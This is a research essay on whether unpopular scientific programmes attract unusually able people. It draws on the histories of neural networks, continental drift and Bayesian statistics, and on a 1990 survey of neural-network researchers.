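Minsky said in 1981 that no further significant paper on perceptrons had appeared in the ten years after the book. Olazaran names twelve people who worked on neural networks or related subjects during the 1970s, and says his list is incomplete. Five were in Europe (Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Geoffrey Hinton and Igor Aleksander), five in the United States (Michael Arbib, Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson, Jack Cowan and Leon Cooper) and two in Japan (Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari).

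Judging by their credentials, the programme attracted some very able people while it was unpopular, and many of them came from other disciplines. Cooper had won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 1972 for work on superconductivity. Arbib had a doctorate in mathematics from MIT and Grossberg one from Rockefeller University. Hinton had studied experimental psychology at Cambridge before going to Edinburgh, where Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a former professor of theoretical chemistry, supervised both him and Willshaw.

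But Olazaran compiled his list around 1990, after the revival, so it probably leaves out people who tried neural networks and produced nothing of note. Symbolic AI, the dominant programme, also had plenty of talent. Its leading figures, Minsky, John McCarthy, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, had all won the Turing Award by 1975. An observer judging by prizes that year would have concluded that the ablest people had gone into symbolic AI.

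It's also unclear how much these twelve people suffered for their choice. Much of their work in the 1970s was on memory, perception and the organisation of the brain, and they could present it as psychology or neuroscience. The approach was also less marginal in Europe than in the United States. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, he gave brain-related computer research as much attention as symbolic AI. A theoretical neuroscientist in Europe could therefore work on neural networks and still have a normal academic career, but an American computer scientist who wanted ARPA funding probably could not.

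### The PDP group and the first revival

Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting in La Jolla, California, in 1979, because they thought people were working on similar things without knowing it. In 1981, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group. Olazaran lists sixteen members, from psychology, linguistics, computer science, mathematics and neuroscience. One was Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA.

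Some of the others had switched from symbolic research. David Rumelhart, a psychologist, had taught courses in the late 1960s from both *Perceptrons* and a book of Minsky's on symbolic AI, and had followed the symbolic approach in his own work. He changed direction after struggling to explain how people use general knowledge to interpret what they see and hear. Donald Norman, another psychologist in the group, wanted a theory of why human thinking copes so well with errors and missing information. They knew the popular programme well, and its failures on problems they cared about gave them a reason to leave. The unpopularity of neural networks doesn't seem to have attracted them.

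There is also some evidence that the group helped form able researchers. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist, attended a series of roughly annual meetings between 1981 and 1984 that brought together people who had been working in isolation. He remembered the meetings as "very tough but intellectually supportive" and among the most fruitful that many participants had ever attended. This is only the recollection of someone who enjoyed them, but substantial technical results followed.

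In 1985, David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published the Boltzmann machine, which Olazaran regards as the first successful method for training a network with several layers. A year later, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a more practical method, backpropagation. It works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This only works if the units respond gradually to their inputs instead of switching abruptly on or off.

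Backpropagation removed the obstacle that had stopped Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute, but the idea was not new in 1986. Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, and Olazaran reports that earlier proponents met considerable resistance within AI. This is one of the clearest examples of unpopularity holding the field back. Too few people were looking for a solution, and too few were willing to listen, for Werbos's work to have much effect, and a larger field might have made the same progress a decade sooner.

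### Hopfield and other eminent arrivals

John Hopfield, by contrast, came to the field as an established physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had already moved successfully into molecular biology. In 1982 he published a network based on the physics of magnetic materials, in which each atom tends to line up with the magnetic field around it. The network's units influence one another until they settle into a stable pattern, and each stable pattern can serve as a memory. If the network starts with part of a stored pattern, it tends to recover the rest.

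Hopfield told Olazaran that being "a decently known physicist" had helped, because other physicists would read a paper by him that they might have ignored from somebody else. A rough comparison supports him: a technical report that Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated in 1981 made a similar mathematical point about such networks and got far less attention. The engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen estimated that by the start of 1986, Hopfield and his early converts had directly brought in about a third of the people in the field.

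Olazaran argues that the scientific advances brought the physicists in, and that their arrival did not cause the field's acceptance. That may be true of most who came in the late 1980s, but if Hecht-Nielsen was right, it is harder to believe of Hopfield's recruits, because they arrived before backpropagation was widely known. Either way, Hopfield is weak evidence that unpopular programmes attract talented people at the start of their careers. He had made his reputation elsewhere and would still have been a distinguished physicist if the network had led nowhere, and Cooper and Crick had even less to lose.

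The field then grew fast. An American conference on neural networks had 60 participants in 1985 and 160 in 1986. A larger one attracted 1,500 in 1987, and its successor attracted 2,200 in 1988. Widrow came back for the 1986 meeting, where nobody knew him. When a speaker mentioned his work from 1963, he had to raise his hand and introduce himself. In a 1990 survey by Rappa and Debackere, three-quarters of the respondents had entered the field since 1984.

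Funding grew more slowly than attendance. A study for DARPA (formerly ARPA) led to a proposal for a neural-network programme of $390 million over eight years. The agency, which had spent about $500 million on AI in the previous ten years, approved $33 million over 28 months. So even at the height of the excitement, when thousands of people were joining the field, the largest American funder treated neural networks as a secondary investment.

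### The second decline and the Canadian programme

Enthusiasm for neural networks faded again during the 1990s. Networks with many layers were slow and difficult to train, and many researchers came to prefer newer methods such as support vector machines, which had a clearer mathematical theory and did well with small amounts of data. Supporters of these methods also believed that machines should learn from examples, so changing sides was easier than it had been in 1966. The remaining supporters of neural networks had better evidence for their position than Rosenblatt had, including some practical successes such as a system from Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs that banks used to read handwritten cheques.

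Much of the money that kept a group of them together came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organisation with public and private funding. Hinton has said that he moved to Canada in 1987 "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". According to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others successfully proposed a new programme in 2004, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. It aimed to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led it for ten years.

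The programme was small. Sandusky names ten early members besides Hinton: Bengio, Fleet, LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. CIFAR's *Our Story* says the members included neuroscientists, biologists, physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers as well as computer scientists. In 2005 the programme started a week-long summer school in Toronto, with 28 participants chosen by competition. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that CIFAR funds its programmes for five years and renews most of them at least once. By its own account, CIFAR mainly provided fellowships, time, and contact among people who would otherwise have worked apart.

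The list of members is remarkable for a group of this size, but CIFAR has every reason to mention those who became famous. The group's founders could also invite the best people they knew, so its members were not a random sample of the people willing to work on an unpopular idea. At least five of the ten (LeCun, Welling, Salakhutdinov, Zemel and Frey) had been Hinton's students or postdoctoral researchers, so their later success could reflect selection, training or both.

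The case that the funding helped is stronger than the case for selection of talent. With five-year terms, members did not have to convince a sceptical committee every year, and the summer school gave newcomers a way into the field when few departments taught it. But without a comparable group of rejected applicants, it is impossible to know how many members would have carried on anyway. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had all kept working on neural networks through the late 1990s.

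### ImageNet and the role of computing power

The decisive result came in 2012, in an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to assign pictures to 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network whose five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry. Within a few years, neural networks became the standard approach to image recognition, and then to most of AI.

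Very little of the basic method was new. The network learned by backpropagation, which had been well known for 26 years. Its design came from LeCun's work in the late 1980s, which resembled a network that Fukushima had published in 1980. In 2006, Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues had developed a technique for training networks one layer at a time, which helped to revive interest in networks with many layers. CIFAR lists this work among the selected papers of its programme, but the network that became the most famous success did not use the technique.

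The biggest change was in scale. The Mark 1 had 512 adjustable weights, each with its own motor. The 2012 network had about 60 million, and it trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In 1987 Sejnowski had estimated that simulating the brain would take a computer about 100,000 times as fast as the largest then available, and that such a machine might cost $3 million by about 2015 if progress continued at the same rate. The 2012 network needed only a small fraction of that speed, but he was right that the field would have to wait decades for better hardware. Both the graphics cards and the photographs came from outside the neural-network minority.

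More talent in the 1970s would therefore probably not have produced the 2012 result much sooner. It might well have brought forward the smaller successes of the 1980s, which needed far less computing power. One of these was a backgammon network that beat seven other programs at a computer tournament in 1989. In the meantime, the minority contributed practical knowledge of how to make large networks learn, students who had that knowledge, and enough confidence to try when the hardware became cheap. If Hinton's group had given up in 2000, somebody else would probably have trained a large network on ImageNet, but perhaps several years later.

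Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, but only Hinton's career fits the popular belief about unpopular research. In the same period, at least half a dozen people of comparable ability, including Minsky and Marr, tried neural networks and left. People who never considered the subject because their teachers told them it was finished do not appear in the record.

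## Continental drift and Bayesian statistics

Neural networks succeeded only after people outside the field built the necessary hardware. Continental drift and Bayesian statistics, each a minority view for decades, also won acceptance with outside help. New instruments for studying the sea floor helped continental drift, and faster computers helped Bayesian statistics. The minority contributed much more to the final breakthrough in statistics than in geology.

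### The first drifters

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate* (Pellegrini, 2019) traces the idea to the mapmaker Abraham Ortelius in 1596, and the American geologist Frank Taylor published a version in 1910. But Wegener collected much more evidence. *On the origin of continents* (Works in Progress, 2026) recounts how he matched rock formations in South America with others in southern Africa. He also cited identical fossils on continents thousands of miles apart, and traces of ancient glaciers in places now far too warm for them.

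Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since vanished, and they had some good reasons to doubt Wegener. He thought that tidal forces and the Earth's spin pushed the continents through the ocean floor, but these forces are much too weak. He also relied on measurements that put Greenland's drift away from Europe at ten metres a year, several hundred times the true speed.

Wegener's two most important supporters improved his case. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, travelled through South America and published a detailed comparison of its rocks with South Africa's in 1927. A year later the English geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents, which carry the continents along. This was close to the modern explanation, but Holmes admitted that he had no data to support it, according to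 Science News' *How the Earth-shaking theory of plate tectonics was born*.

All three were able by the standards of the time. Before 1912 Wegener had earned a doctorate in astronomy, explored Greenland and written a textbook on the physics of the atmosphere. Holmes had helped to develop radioactive dating of rocks in his early twenties, and du Toit had spent two decades mapping South Africa. But drift's opponents included the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, both among the century's leading scientists in their fields. A few famous examples cannot show which side was abler, and there does not seem to be a systematic comparison of what supporters and opponents had achieved before they took sides.

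Drift was also much less unpopular in some places than in others. Frankel's *The Continental Drift Controversy*, a four-volume history based partly on interviews with the participants, describes a favourable reception in India and South America and a mixed one in Britain. In South Africa, drift's chief advocate was du Toit, the country's best-known geologist. A young South African who supported drift in the 1930s therefore risked little at home, so that choice is poor evidence of how able people respond to unpopularity.

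### Why American geologists rejected drift

American geologists were the most hostile to drift. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* (2000) quotes Rollin Chamberlin's complaint that they would have to "forget everything that has been learned in the last 70 years". Europeans were more receptive, although they had no proven mechanism for drift either. This counts against the usual textbook explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents.

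Oreskes (1999) argued in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* that drift conflicted with American standards of good scientific practice. Lateral's *Faultlines in geology* quotes her describing the American ideal of method as "empirical, inductive, and modest". To someone with that ideal, Wegener seemed to have started with a grand theory and then looked for facts to support it.

Frankel attributed the difference to local rocks. Geologists had no standard way of taking field notes, so they mainly trusted their own observations and those of people they knew. If the rocks near them had no puzzling features that drift could explain, they had little reason to take it seriously. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence was.

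*American Intransigence* (2007) offers a third explanation, attributing the rejection of continental drift to a few powerful geologists. It argues that a famous 1926 symposium in New York mattered little, and that the final blow to the theory was a pair of coordinated articles that Bailey Willis and Charles Schuchert published in 1932.

Americans who went to Antarctica provide a rough test of these explanations. According to Frankel, William Long and Warren Hamilton both came to support drift after working there. Their American training had not changed, so local rocks seem to have mattered more than method in their case. But they went in the late 1950s, when other evidence for drift was also improving. Australia fits Frankel's explanation poorly. Its glacial deposits and fossils are similar to those of the other southern continents, yet fixed continents remained the popular view there until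 the mid-1960s.

None of the three explanations depends on ability. If geologists supported drift mainly because of where they worked and whom they trusted, its supporters were probably about as able as other geologists in the same region. Travel may be an exception. Works in Progress notes that the strongest supporters tended to be the rare geologists who had visited several continents, and those geologists may have been more enterprising than most.

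### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

A scientist can think that a theory is probably wrong and still think that somebody should work on it. The philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber (2012) distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as established, from pursuing it, which means only developing and testing it. They argued that drift was worth pursuing long before there was enough evidence to accept it, because it explained many otherwise unrelated facts and suggested what to investigate next. Du Toit's trip to South America was one such investigation. In their view, it was reasonable for geologists in the 1920s to decline to accept drift, but unreasonable to dismiss it as unworthy of research.

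A participant recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that even in the 1960s, most earth scientists adopted plate tectonics before anyone had demonstrated it, and set aside a few major observations that seemed to contradict it. Pellegrini thinks that philosophers who explain such changes by evidence alone leave out social influences. In a reply to Weber and Šešelja, Pellegrini notes that some scientists supported drift without knowing the literature, while others rejected it even after plate tectonics. This is a fair objection to some accounts of why people changed their minds, but it has little bearing on whether drift deserved more research in 1925.

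Another philosopher, Miriam Solomon, used the drift debate to argue that individual biases can be good for science. People give too much weight to the evidence they know best. Geologists who knew the southern continents therefore tended to work on drift, and most of those who knew only North America worked on other ideas. Geologists as a group thus spread their effort across competing ideas, even though few of them had weighed all the evidence impartially.

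If Solomon is right, an unpopular programme can survive without attracting anyone unusually able or independent-minded. But nothing ensures that biases will lead a sensible number of people to each programme. In the United States, they seem to have led too few people to work on drift.

### Magnetic rocks and the sea floor

Drift had few followers left by the 1940s, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*. The first important new evidence came from British physicists. Patrick Blackett, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1948, built a very sensitive magnetometer to test his own theory of why planets and stars have magnetic fields. The theory failed, but the instrument could also measure the faint magnetism of old rocks.

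When lava cools, its iron-bearing minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field, which is roughly horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles. If a rock formed at latitude *λ* and its magnetism dips below the horizontal at an angle *I*, then tan *I* = 2 tan *λ*. New lava in southern England, at 51 degrees north, would have a magnetic dip of about 68 degrees. An old English rock with a dip of 30 degrees would have formed only 16 degrees from the equator, if nothing had tilted it since.

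A result like this could mean that England had moved or that the magnetic pole had. To find out which, researchers compared continents. If only the pole had moved, European and American rocks of the same age should point to the same ancient pole. The rocks pointed to different poles, and most of the difference disappeared if the Atlantic was closed on the map. Keith Runcorn, who led one of the British groups, at first thought that only the pole had moved, but changed his mind in the mid-1950s.

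Runcorn's student Edward Irving saw before Runcorn did that the measurements supported drift, but Cambridge refused him a doctorate in 1954. A study that judged supporters of drift by their academic records at the time would have counted Irving, one of the best of them, as a failure.

Many geologists distrusted these measurements, and the evidence that convinced them came from the sea floor. After the Second World War, ships with sonar mapped a chain of underwater mountains more than 72,000 kilometres long, with a crack along its crest. In the early 1960s Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, and Robert Dietz, a geophysicist, separately proposed that hot rock rises beneath these ridges and forms new sea floor, which spreads out on both sides. They used Holmes's idea of circulating rock, but in their version the sea floor moved too, so the continents didn't have to plough through it.

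In 1963 Fred Vine, a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews worked out how to test whether the sea floor spreads. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and new sea floor takes on the direction of the field as it cools. If the sea floor spreads, it should have matching stripes of normal and reversed magnetism on either side of a ridge. The stripes also show how fast it spreads. If a boundary between two stripes formed a million years ago and now lies 20 kilometres from the ridge, that side has moved 2 centimetres a year. A Canadian geophysicist, Lawrence Morley, had the same idea that year, but journals rejected it.

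Two years later Tuzo Wilson, a geophysicist at Toronto, predicted which way the faults between sections of ridge should slip if the sea floor was spreading. Lynn Sykes, who had just finished a doctorate, soon confirmed the prediction using earthquake records. Sykes presented earthquake evidence at a meeting of about 100 scientists in New York in 1966, along with new data on the stripes. The French geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, once a sceptic of sea-floor spreading, later wrote that this meeting had clearly settled the debate in favour of moving continents.

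The last step was to describe how the pieces move. Jason Morgan at Princeton, and separately Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, treated the Earth's surface as a set of rigid plates. By an eighteenth-century theorem, a rigid plate can move over a sphere only by turning about an axis through the centre. Its speed at any point is *ωR* sin *θ*, where *ω* is the rate of turning, *R* is the Earth's radius and *θ* is the angle between the point and the axis. Researchers could therefore use a few measurements along one edge of a plate to predict its motion everywhere else. By 1970 nearly all earth scientists accepted the theory.

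### Newcomers, naval money and age

| Person | Main contribution | Age | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener | Case for drift, 1912 | 31 | Astronomy and meteorology |
| Du Toit | Comparison of two continents, 1927 | 49 | Geology |
| Holmes | Currents beneath the continents, 1928 | 38 | Physics and geology |
| Hess | Sea-floor spreading, 1962 | 56 | Geology and wartime naval service |
| Vine | Magnetic stripes, 1963 | 24 | Marine geophysics |
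| Matthews | Magnetic stripes, 1963 | 32 | Geology and marine geophysics |
| Wilson | Faults between ridges, 1965 | 56 | Physics and geology |
| McKenzie | Rigid plates, 1967 | 25 | Physics and geophysics |
| Morgan | Rigid plates, 1968 | 32 | Physics |

None of the last six had built a career on supporting drift, and Wilson had spent years defending the older theory that mountains form because the Earth is shrinking. Newcomers to the idea did most of the decisive work, using data that Wegener and du Toit could not have collected. Drift's loyal supporters contributed the basic hypothesis, the evidence from the southern continents and Holmes's mechanism. But Works in Progress describes the theory as discovered twice, by two groups working almost independently.

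The US Navy, which wanted magnetic maps to help submarines navigate, provided nearly 90 percent of academic funding for oceanography in the 1950s. How much this funding helped is disputed. The geophysicist John Milsom points out that the first survey to reveal the stripes was a civilian mapping project, and that the head of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography paid for its magnetic measurements out of a discretionary budget.

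In a 2025 lecture, Oreskes went further and argued that the main pieces of plate tectonics were in place in the 1930s and that naval secrecy delayed the theory by three decades. Milsom replies that the instruments needed to find the stripes did not exist before the war. This seems a strong objection to a delay of thirty years, though secrecy could still have delayed the theory by a few years. A funder of drift research in the 1930s might have achieved more by paying for better instruments than by supporting more researchers who favoured drift.

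The table also gives some reason to doubt the common belief, usually traced to the physicist Max Planck, that new theories win because their opponents die and the young take over. The sociologist Peter Messeri (1988) found that older earth scientists were among the first to adopt the new theory, while it was still controversial. Hess and Wilson fit this pattern, as established professors who could risk being wrong. Vine and McKenzie did important work when they were very young, but Messeri's finding makes it harder to believe that the early converts were mostly brave young outsiders.

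### Harold Jeffreys on both sides

Jeffreys never accepted continental drift. Two American critics of plate tectonics were still citing him in 1974 for the claim that the Earth's interior could not circulate as the theory required. In statistics, however, he was one of the few people who defended Bayesian methods in the 1930s, when most statisticians were abandoning them.

Jeffreys was exceptionally able, and he supported Bayesian statistics when it was unpopular while helping to keep continental drift unpopular. He is only one case, but he gives us a reason not to assume that able people generally favour unpopular ideas, or that they can reliably tell which ones will succeed.

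### What Bayesians believed

Bayesian statistics uses probabilities to describe how sure someone is about an unknown quantity. The prior is the set of probabilities she gives to its possible values before seeing the data, and the posterior is the set she should have afterwards. Each value's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if that value were true. In symbols, *p*(*θ*|*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*|*θ*) *p*(*θ*), where *θ* is the unknown quantity and *y* is the data.

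Suppose a treatment helps 7 of 10 patients. Someone who began by thinking every success rate equally likely should now be 89 percent sure that the true rate is above one half. Someone who began with the same belief plus the equivalent of ten earlier successes and ten earlier failures should be only 76 percent sure. Critics objected that a scientific result should not depend on the beliefs of the person calculating it.

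The rival methods, called frequentist, don't use a prior. Frequentists ask how often a procedure would mislead its users if repeated many times. A frequentist might report that a treatment with a true success rate of one half would help at least 7 of 10 patients 17 percent of the time. This avoids the argument about priors, but it doesn't give the probability that the treatment works more than half the time, which is probably what a doctor wants to know.

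*When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* (Fienberg, 2006) describes how Bayesian methods, then called inverse probability, dominated practical statistics until the 1920s. Ronald Fisher learned them as a student at Cambridge, then developed an alternative that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson extended. Fisher was arguably the most able statistician of the twentieth century, so the Bayesian programme, like neural networks, lost at least one outstanding researcher as it became unpopular.

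### The Bayesian minority

About six people attended Jeffreys's statistics lectures at Cambridge after the Second World War. Fienberg searched an index of statistical publications and found only one "Bayesian" paper from before the 1960s, partly because the word was still new. Thomas Leonard (2021), a Bayesian statistician, writes that a published Bayesian paper was "a rare gem indeed" in the 1960s and early 1970s, whereas many thousands now appear each year.

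The group's members came from several fields. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who became a professor of actuarial science, developed a theory of probability as personal belief. I. J. Good had been Alan Turing's statistical assistant at Bletchley Park, where they used Bayesian reasoning to break German codes. Leonard Savage had worked in a wartime research group at Columbia University. His 1954 book showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of consistency must act as if she assigns probabilities to uncertain events and chooses the option with the best expected result.

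Savage joined the minority without setting out to. In the same book he tried to use his axioms to justify frequentist methods, and only later recognised that the attempt had failed. Dennis Lindley, who became the leading British Bayesian, also began by trying to give Fisher's methods a logical basis, as he recalled in a passage quoted in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part V)*.

Robert Schlaifer trained as a classical historian. When Harvard Business School asked him to teach statistics, he decided that the standard books did not help managers make decisions, so he worked out a Bayesian approach from scratch and developed it with the mathematician Howard Raiffa.

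Most of these people had shown their ability long before Bayesian statistics became popular. But the mainstream had at least as many able people. Savage's wartime colleagues at Columbia included Abraham Wald, one of the most important theorists of the period, who used Bayesian mathematics mainly to find methods that did well by frequentist standards. The Bayesians seem to have shared an interest in logical foundations or in practical decisions.

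The controversy over Bayesian statistics was part of its appeal for Mike West. In *A Conversation with Mike West* (2025), he recalls finding frequentist textbooks hard going as an undergraduate in the late 1970s. A new professor, Adrian Smith, introduced him to Bayesian statistics, and its mixture of philosophy and scientific politics caught his interest. The popular belief about unpopular research depends on this kind of attraction, but West's account is one man's memory from more than forty years later.

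The Bayesians were few, but some held powerful positions. Savage chaired the statistics department at Chicago during the 1950s, and Bayesians helped to found or build the departments at Wisconsin, Yale and Carnegie Mellon in the 1960s. Lindley ran a strongly Bayesian department at University College London. Smith, José Bernardo and Tony O'Hagan were among its doctoral students, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2014). Lindley also helped found the Valencia meetings, conferences that Bernardo organised in Spain every four years or so. A student who joined this group had teachers, colleagues and some prospect of a job, which Wegener's followers in the United States mostly lacked.

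### How simulation changed statistics

Until the late 1980s, Bayesians often could not do the calculations their theory required. To get a useful answer from a posterior, they usually had to average over every possible combination of values of the unknowns. With 20 unknowns and ten possible values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations. *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) explains that a computer can avoid this by drawing random values from the posterior and averaging those instead. With *M* independent draws, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*, however many unknowns there are.

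It is often impossible to draw from the posterior directly, but physicists at Los Alamos had published a method for solving a similar problem in 1953. The method takes small random steps among the possible values, always accepting a step to a more probable value and sometimes accepting a step to a less probable one. Over time it visits each value roughly in proportion to its probability. Their simulations were tiny by later standards, with no more than 64 rounds after a short warm-up, and took four or five hours on the Los Alamos computer. Keith Hastings introduced a more general version to statisticians in 1970, but it had little immediate effect.

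Gibbs sampling was the version that finally caught on. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the true average exam score at each of 50 schools, and also how much schools differ in general. Estimating everything at once is hard, but she could easily estimate either the averages or how much schools differ if she knew the other. Gibbs sampling starts with a guess and alternates between the two, each time drawing random values based on the latest values of the other. After enough rounds, the draws behave like draws from the posterior for all the unknowns together.

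Two mathematicians, Stuart and Donald Geman, used the method in 1984 to restore damaged images. Martin Tanner and Wing Wong published a closely related one in 1987. But most statisticians took notice only when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed in a 1990 paper how widely the method applied. In *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Robert and Casella (2008) still remembered the audience's shock when Smith presented the idea at a workshop in Quebec in 1989. In February 1991, a three-day workshop at Ohio State University had 25 talks on Bayesian simulation. The same year, a program called BUGS made Gibbs sampling available to people who could not write their own software.

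The International Society for Bayesian Analysis began in 1992. In May 1992 the Royal Statistical Society in London held a meeting on the new methods, and the published discussion ran to 49 pages. Peter Clifford, who opened it, joked that Bayesians used to be recognisable by their habit of meeting in isolated parts of Spain, and said that for statistics "isolation is counter-productive".

Slow computers explain only part of the 37 years between the Los Alamos paper and Gelfand and Smith's. In *From EM to Data Augmentation*, Tanner and Wong (2011) argue that physicists and statisticians worked on problems with different structures, so statisticians had trouble seeing that the method applied to theirs. Julian Besag, who came close to Gibbs sampling in the 1970s, doubted it would be much use. Robert and Casella think everything needed was available by the mid-1980s. A larger or better-connected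 Bayesian community might therefore have made the breakthrough a few years sooner, though probably not decades.

### Lindley's forecast

In 1975 Lindley predicted that statistics would be Bayesian in the twenty-first century. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog remembers the psychologist Ward Edwards telling students at Michigan in 1966 to ignore their statistics course, because Bayesian methods would soon change everything.

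Lindley was right that Bayesian methods would become respectable and common, but they have not replaced other methods. In *The rise and fall of Bayesian statistics* (2025), Gelman estimates that "Peak Bayes" came around 2010. Bayesian work has continued to grow since then, but statistics and machine learning have grown faster, so its share has fallen. Gelman, a leading Bayesian, is giving his impressions rather than a count of papers, but he has no obvious reason to understate his own side's success.

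The majority also came round for different reasons from the ones Lindley had hoped for. In *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lecture*, shortly before the breakthrough, Lindley considered why the Bayesian view had not had the success its logic deserved, and he thought the most important objection was that probabilities are hard to assess. Simulation did not make priors easier to choose. Gelman still complains of a "Bayesian cringe", a feeling among users that they should apologise for including prior information, and admits that he often uses priors that contain almost none.

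In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) praised the quality of the papers at the 1998 Valencia meeting, which he had attended, but thought that many participants did not fully appreciate the philosophy behind them. Most of the new Bayesians had joined the field because its methods now solved their problems.

### What the two minorities contributed

Both breakthroughs depended on tools from outsiders, the Los Alamos physicists and the designers of marine magnetometers, who were not trying to help an unpopular programme. But in statistics, Smith, a member of the minority, showed everyone else what the tool could do. He had trained in Lindley's department and translated de Finetti's main book into English, and Lindley told Statistics Views that he was "the brightest student I've ever had". Bayesians had spent thirty years designing models that they could not compute, so they had many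 uses ready when simulation arrived.

Nobody had to believe in continental drift to see that the magnetic stripes were strange. Oceanographers would have found the stripes even if there had been no drifters after 1930, and would probably have reached plate tectonics within a few years of when they did. Without any Bayesians after 1930, however, statisticians might have treated simulation as a specialised technique from physics for much longer. The Bayesian minority is therefore the better argument for supporting an unpopular programme through its lean years, even though the American drifters suffered more for being unpopular.

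## Surveys and career data on who enters early

Case histories mostly cover people who became famous, but surveys can also reach a programme's ordinary members. In the most direct survey on this question, from 1990, Rappa and Debackere asked neural-network researchers around the world when they had entered the field, why they had chosen it and how long they meant to stay. They could then compare people who had joined while the field was unpopular with people who had joined during the boom.

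### The 1990 survey

Rappa and Debackere searched books, journals and conference proceedings from 1988 and 1989 and found more than 3,000 people working on neural networks. In February 1990 they posted a twelve-page questionnaire to the 2,037 people, in 35 countries, for whom they had exact addresses. About 1,875 copies seem to have arrived, and 720 people replied, a respectable 38 percent for such a long form. The respondents did not differ significantly from the full list in country, type of institution or discipline, but people who felt strongly about the subject may still have been more willing to answer.

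A quarter of the respondents counted as pioneers because they had entered the field before it was widely accepted. Rappa and Debackere chose the cut-off date based on the field's history and how quickly people had joined. This definition doesn't require a pioneer to have discovered anything, so the survey is more useful here than a list of prize-winners.

Their closest comparison covers 377 respondents who worked at universities, of whom 95 were pioneers.

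| | Pioneers | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who entered as students | Nearly 70% | About 54% |
| Average age at entry, students | 24.3 | 25.8 |
| Average age at entry, graduates | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| Professional experience at entry, graduates | 8.1 years | 8.8 years |
| How much longer they planned to stay | More than 10 years | 2 to 5 years |

Students may find it easier to join an unpopular field because they have no reputation to protect and do not yet need grants. But Rappa and Debackere pointed out that the survey may overstate the share of pioneers who entered as students. Those who entered after graduating were about ten years older at entry, so more of them would have retired before the survey.

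### Motives

Respondents to the questionnaire rated the importance of ten possible reasons for taking up neural networks on a scale from 1 to 7. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the subject's intellectual appeal, and less to the opinions of leading researchers, other people's successes, the prospect of recognition, the availability of funding and the lack of other promising topics. Pioneers who had entered as students gave much the same answers as those who had entered later in their careers. Rappa and Debackere's *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field* (1995) reports that early entrants still differed from late ones after controls for cohort and experience.

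Rappa and Debackere concluded that some scientists have a "pioneering spirit" from the start of their careers. But circumstances could explain part of the pattern. Funding and other people's successes can hardly have drawn anyone to neural networks in 1975, because there was little of either. If the same person had joined in 1987 instead, they might have rated both as important reasons.

Circumstances explain the difference in intellectual appeal less well, since people could find the subject fascinating in either period. But many pioneers were recalling decisions they had made long before, and by 1990 the field's success had vindicated them. They may have remembered their fascination more easily than the accident of which supervisor had room for a student.

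Pioneers reported about as much encouragement from their supervisors and colleagues as later entrants did, which suggests they were not especially isolated. Although most of computer science may have disapproved of neural networks, the people who joined seem usually to have worked somewhere that welcomed the subject, as supporters of continental drift did in South Africa. Anyone whose supervisor objected may never have started. Among the pioneers, those who entered as students gave more weight to the chance of starting a company than those who entered after graduating, which suggests that some pioneers were not indifferent to money.

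The survey is fairly good evidence that people who joined in the lean years and stayed did so largely because they liked the subject. It is weaker evidence that they were a different kind of person from people who joined later, because the two groups faced such different choices.

### Persistence

The survey also asked how long people would keep working on neural networks if the field kept progressing at its current rate. Pioneers typically answered more than ten years, while later entrants, whether students or graduates, answered two to five years. The gap remained when Rappa and Debackere compared people of similar age and experience.

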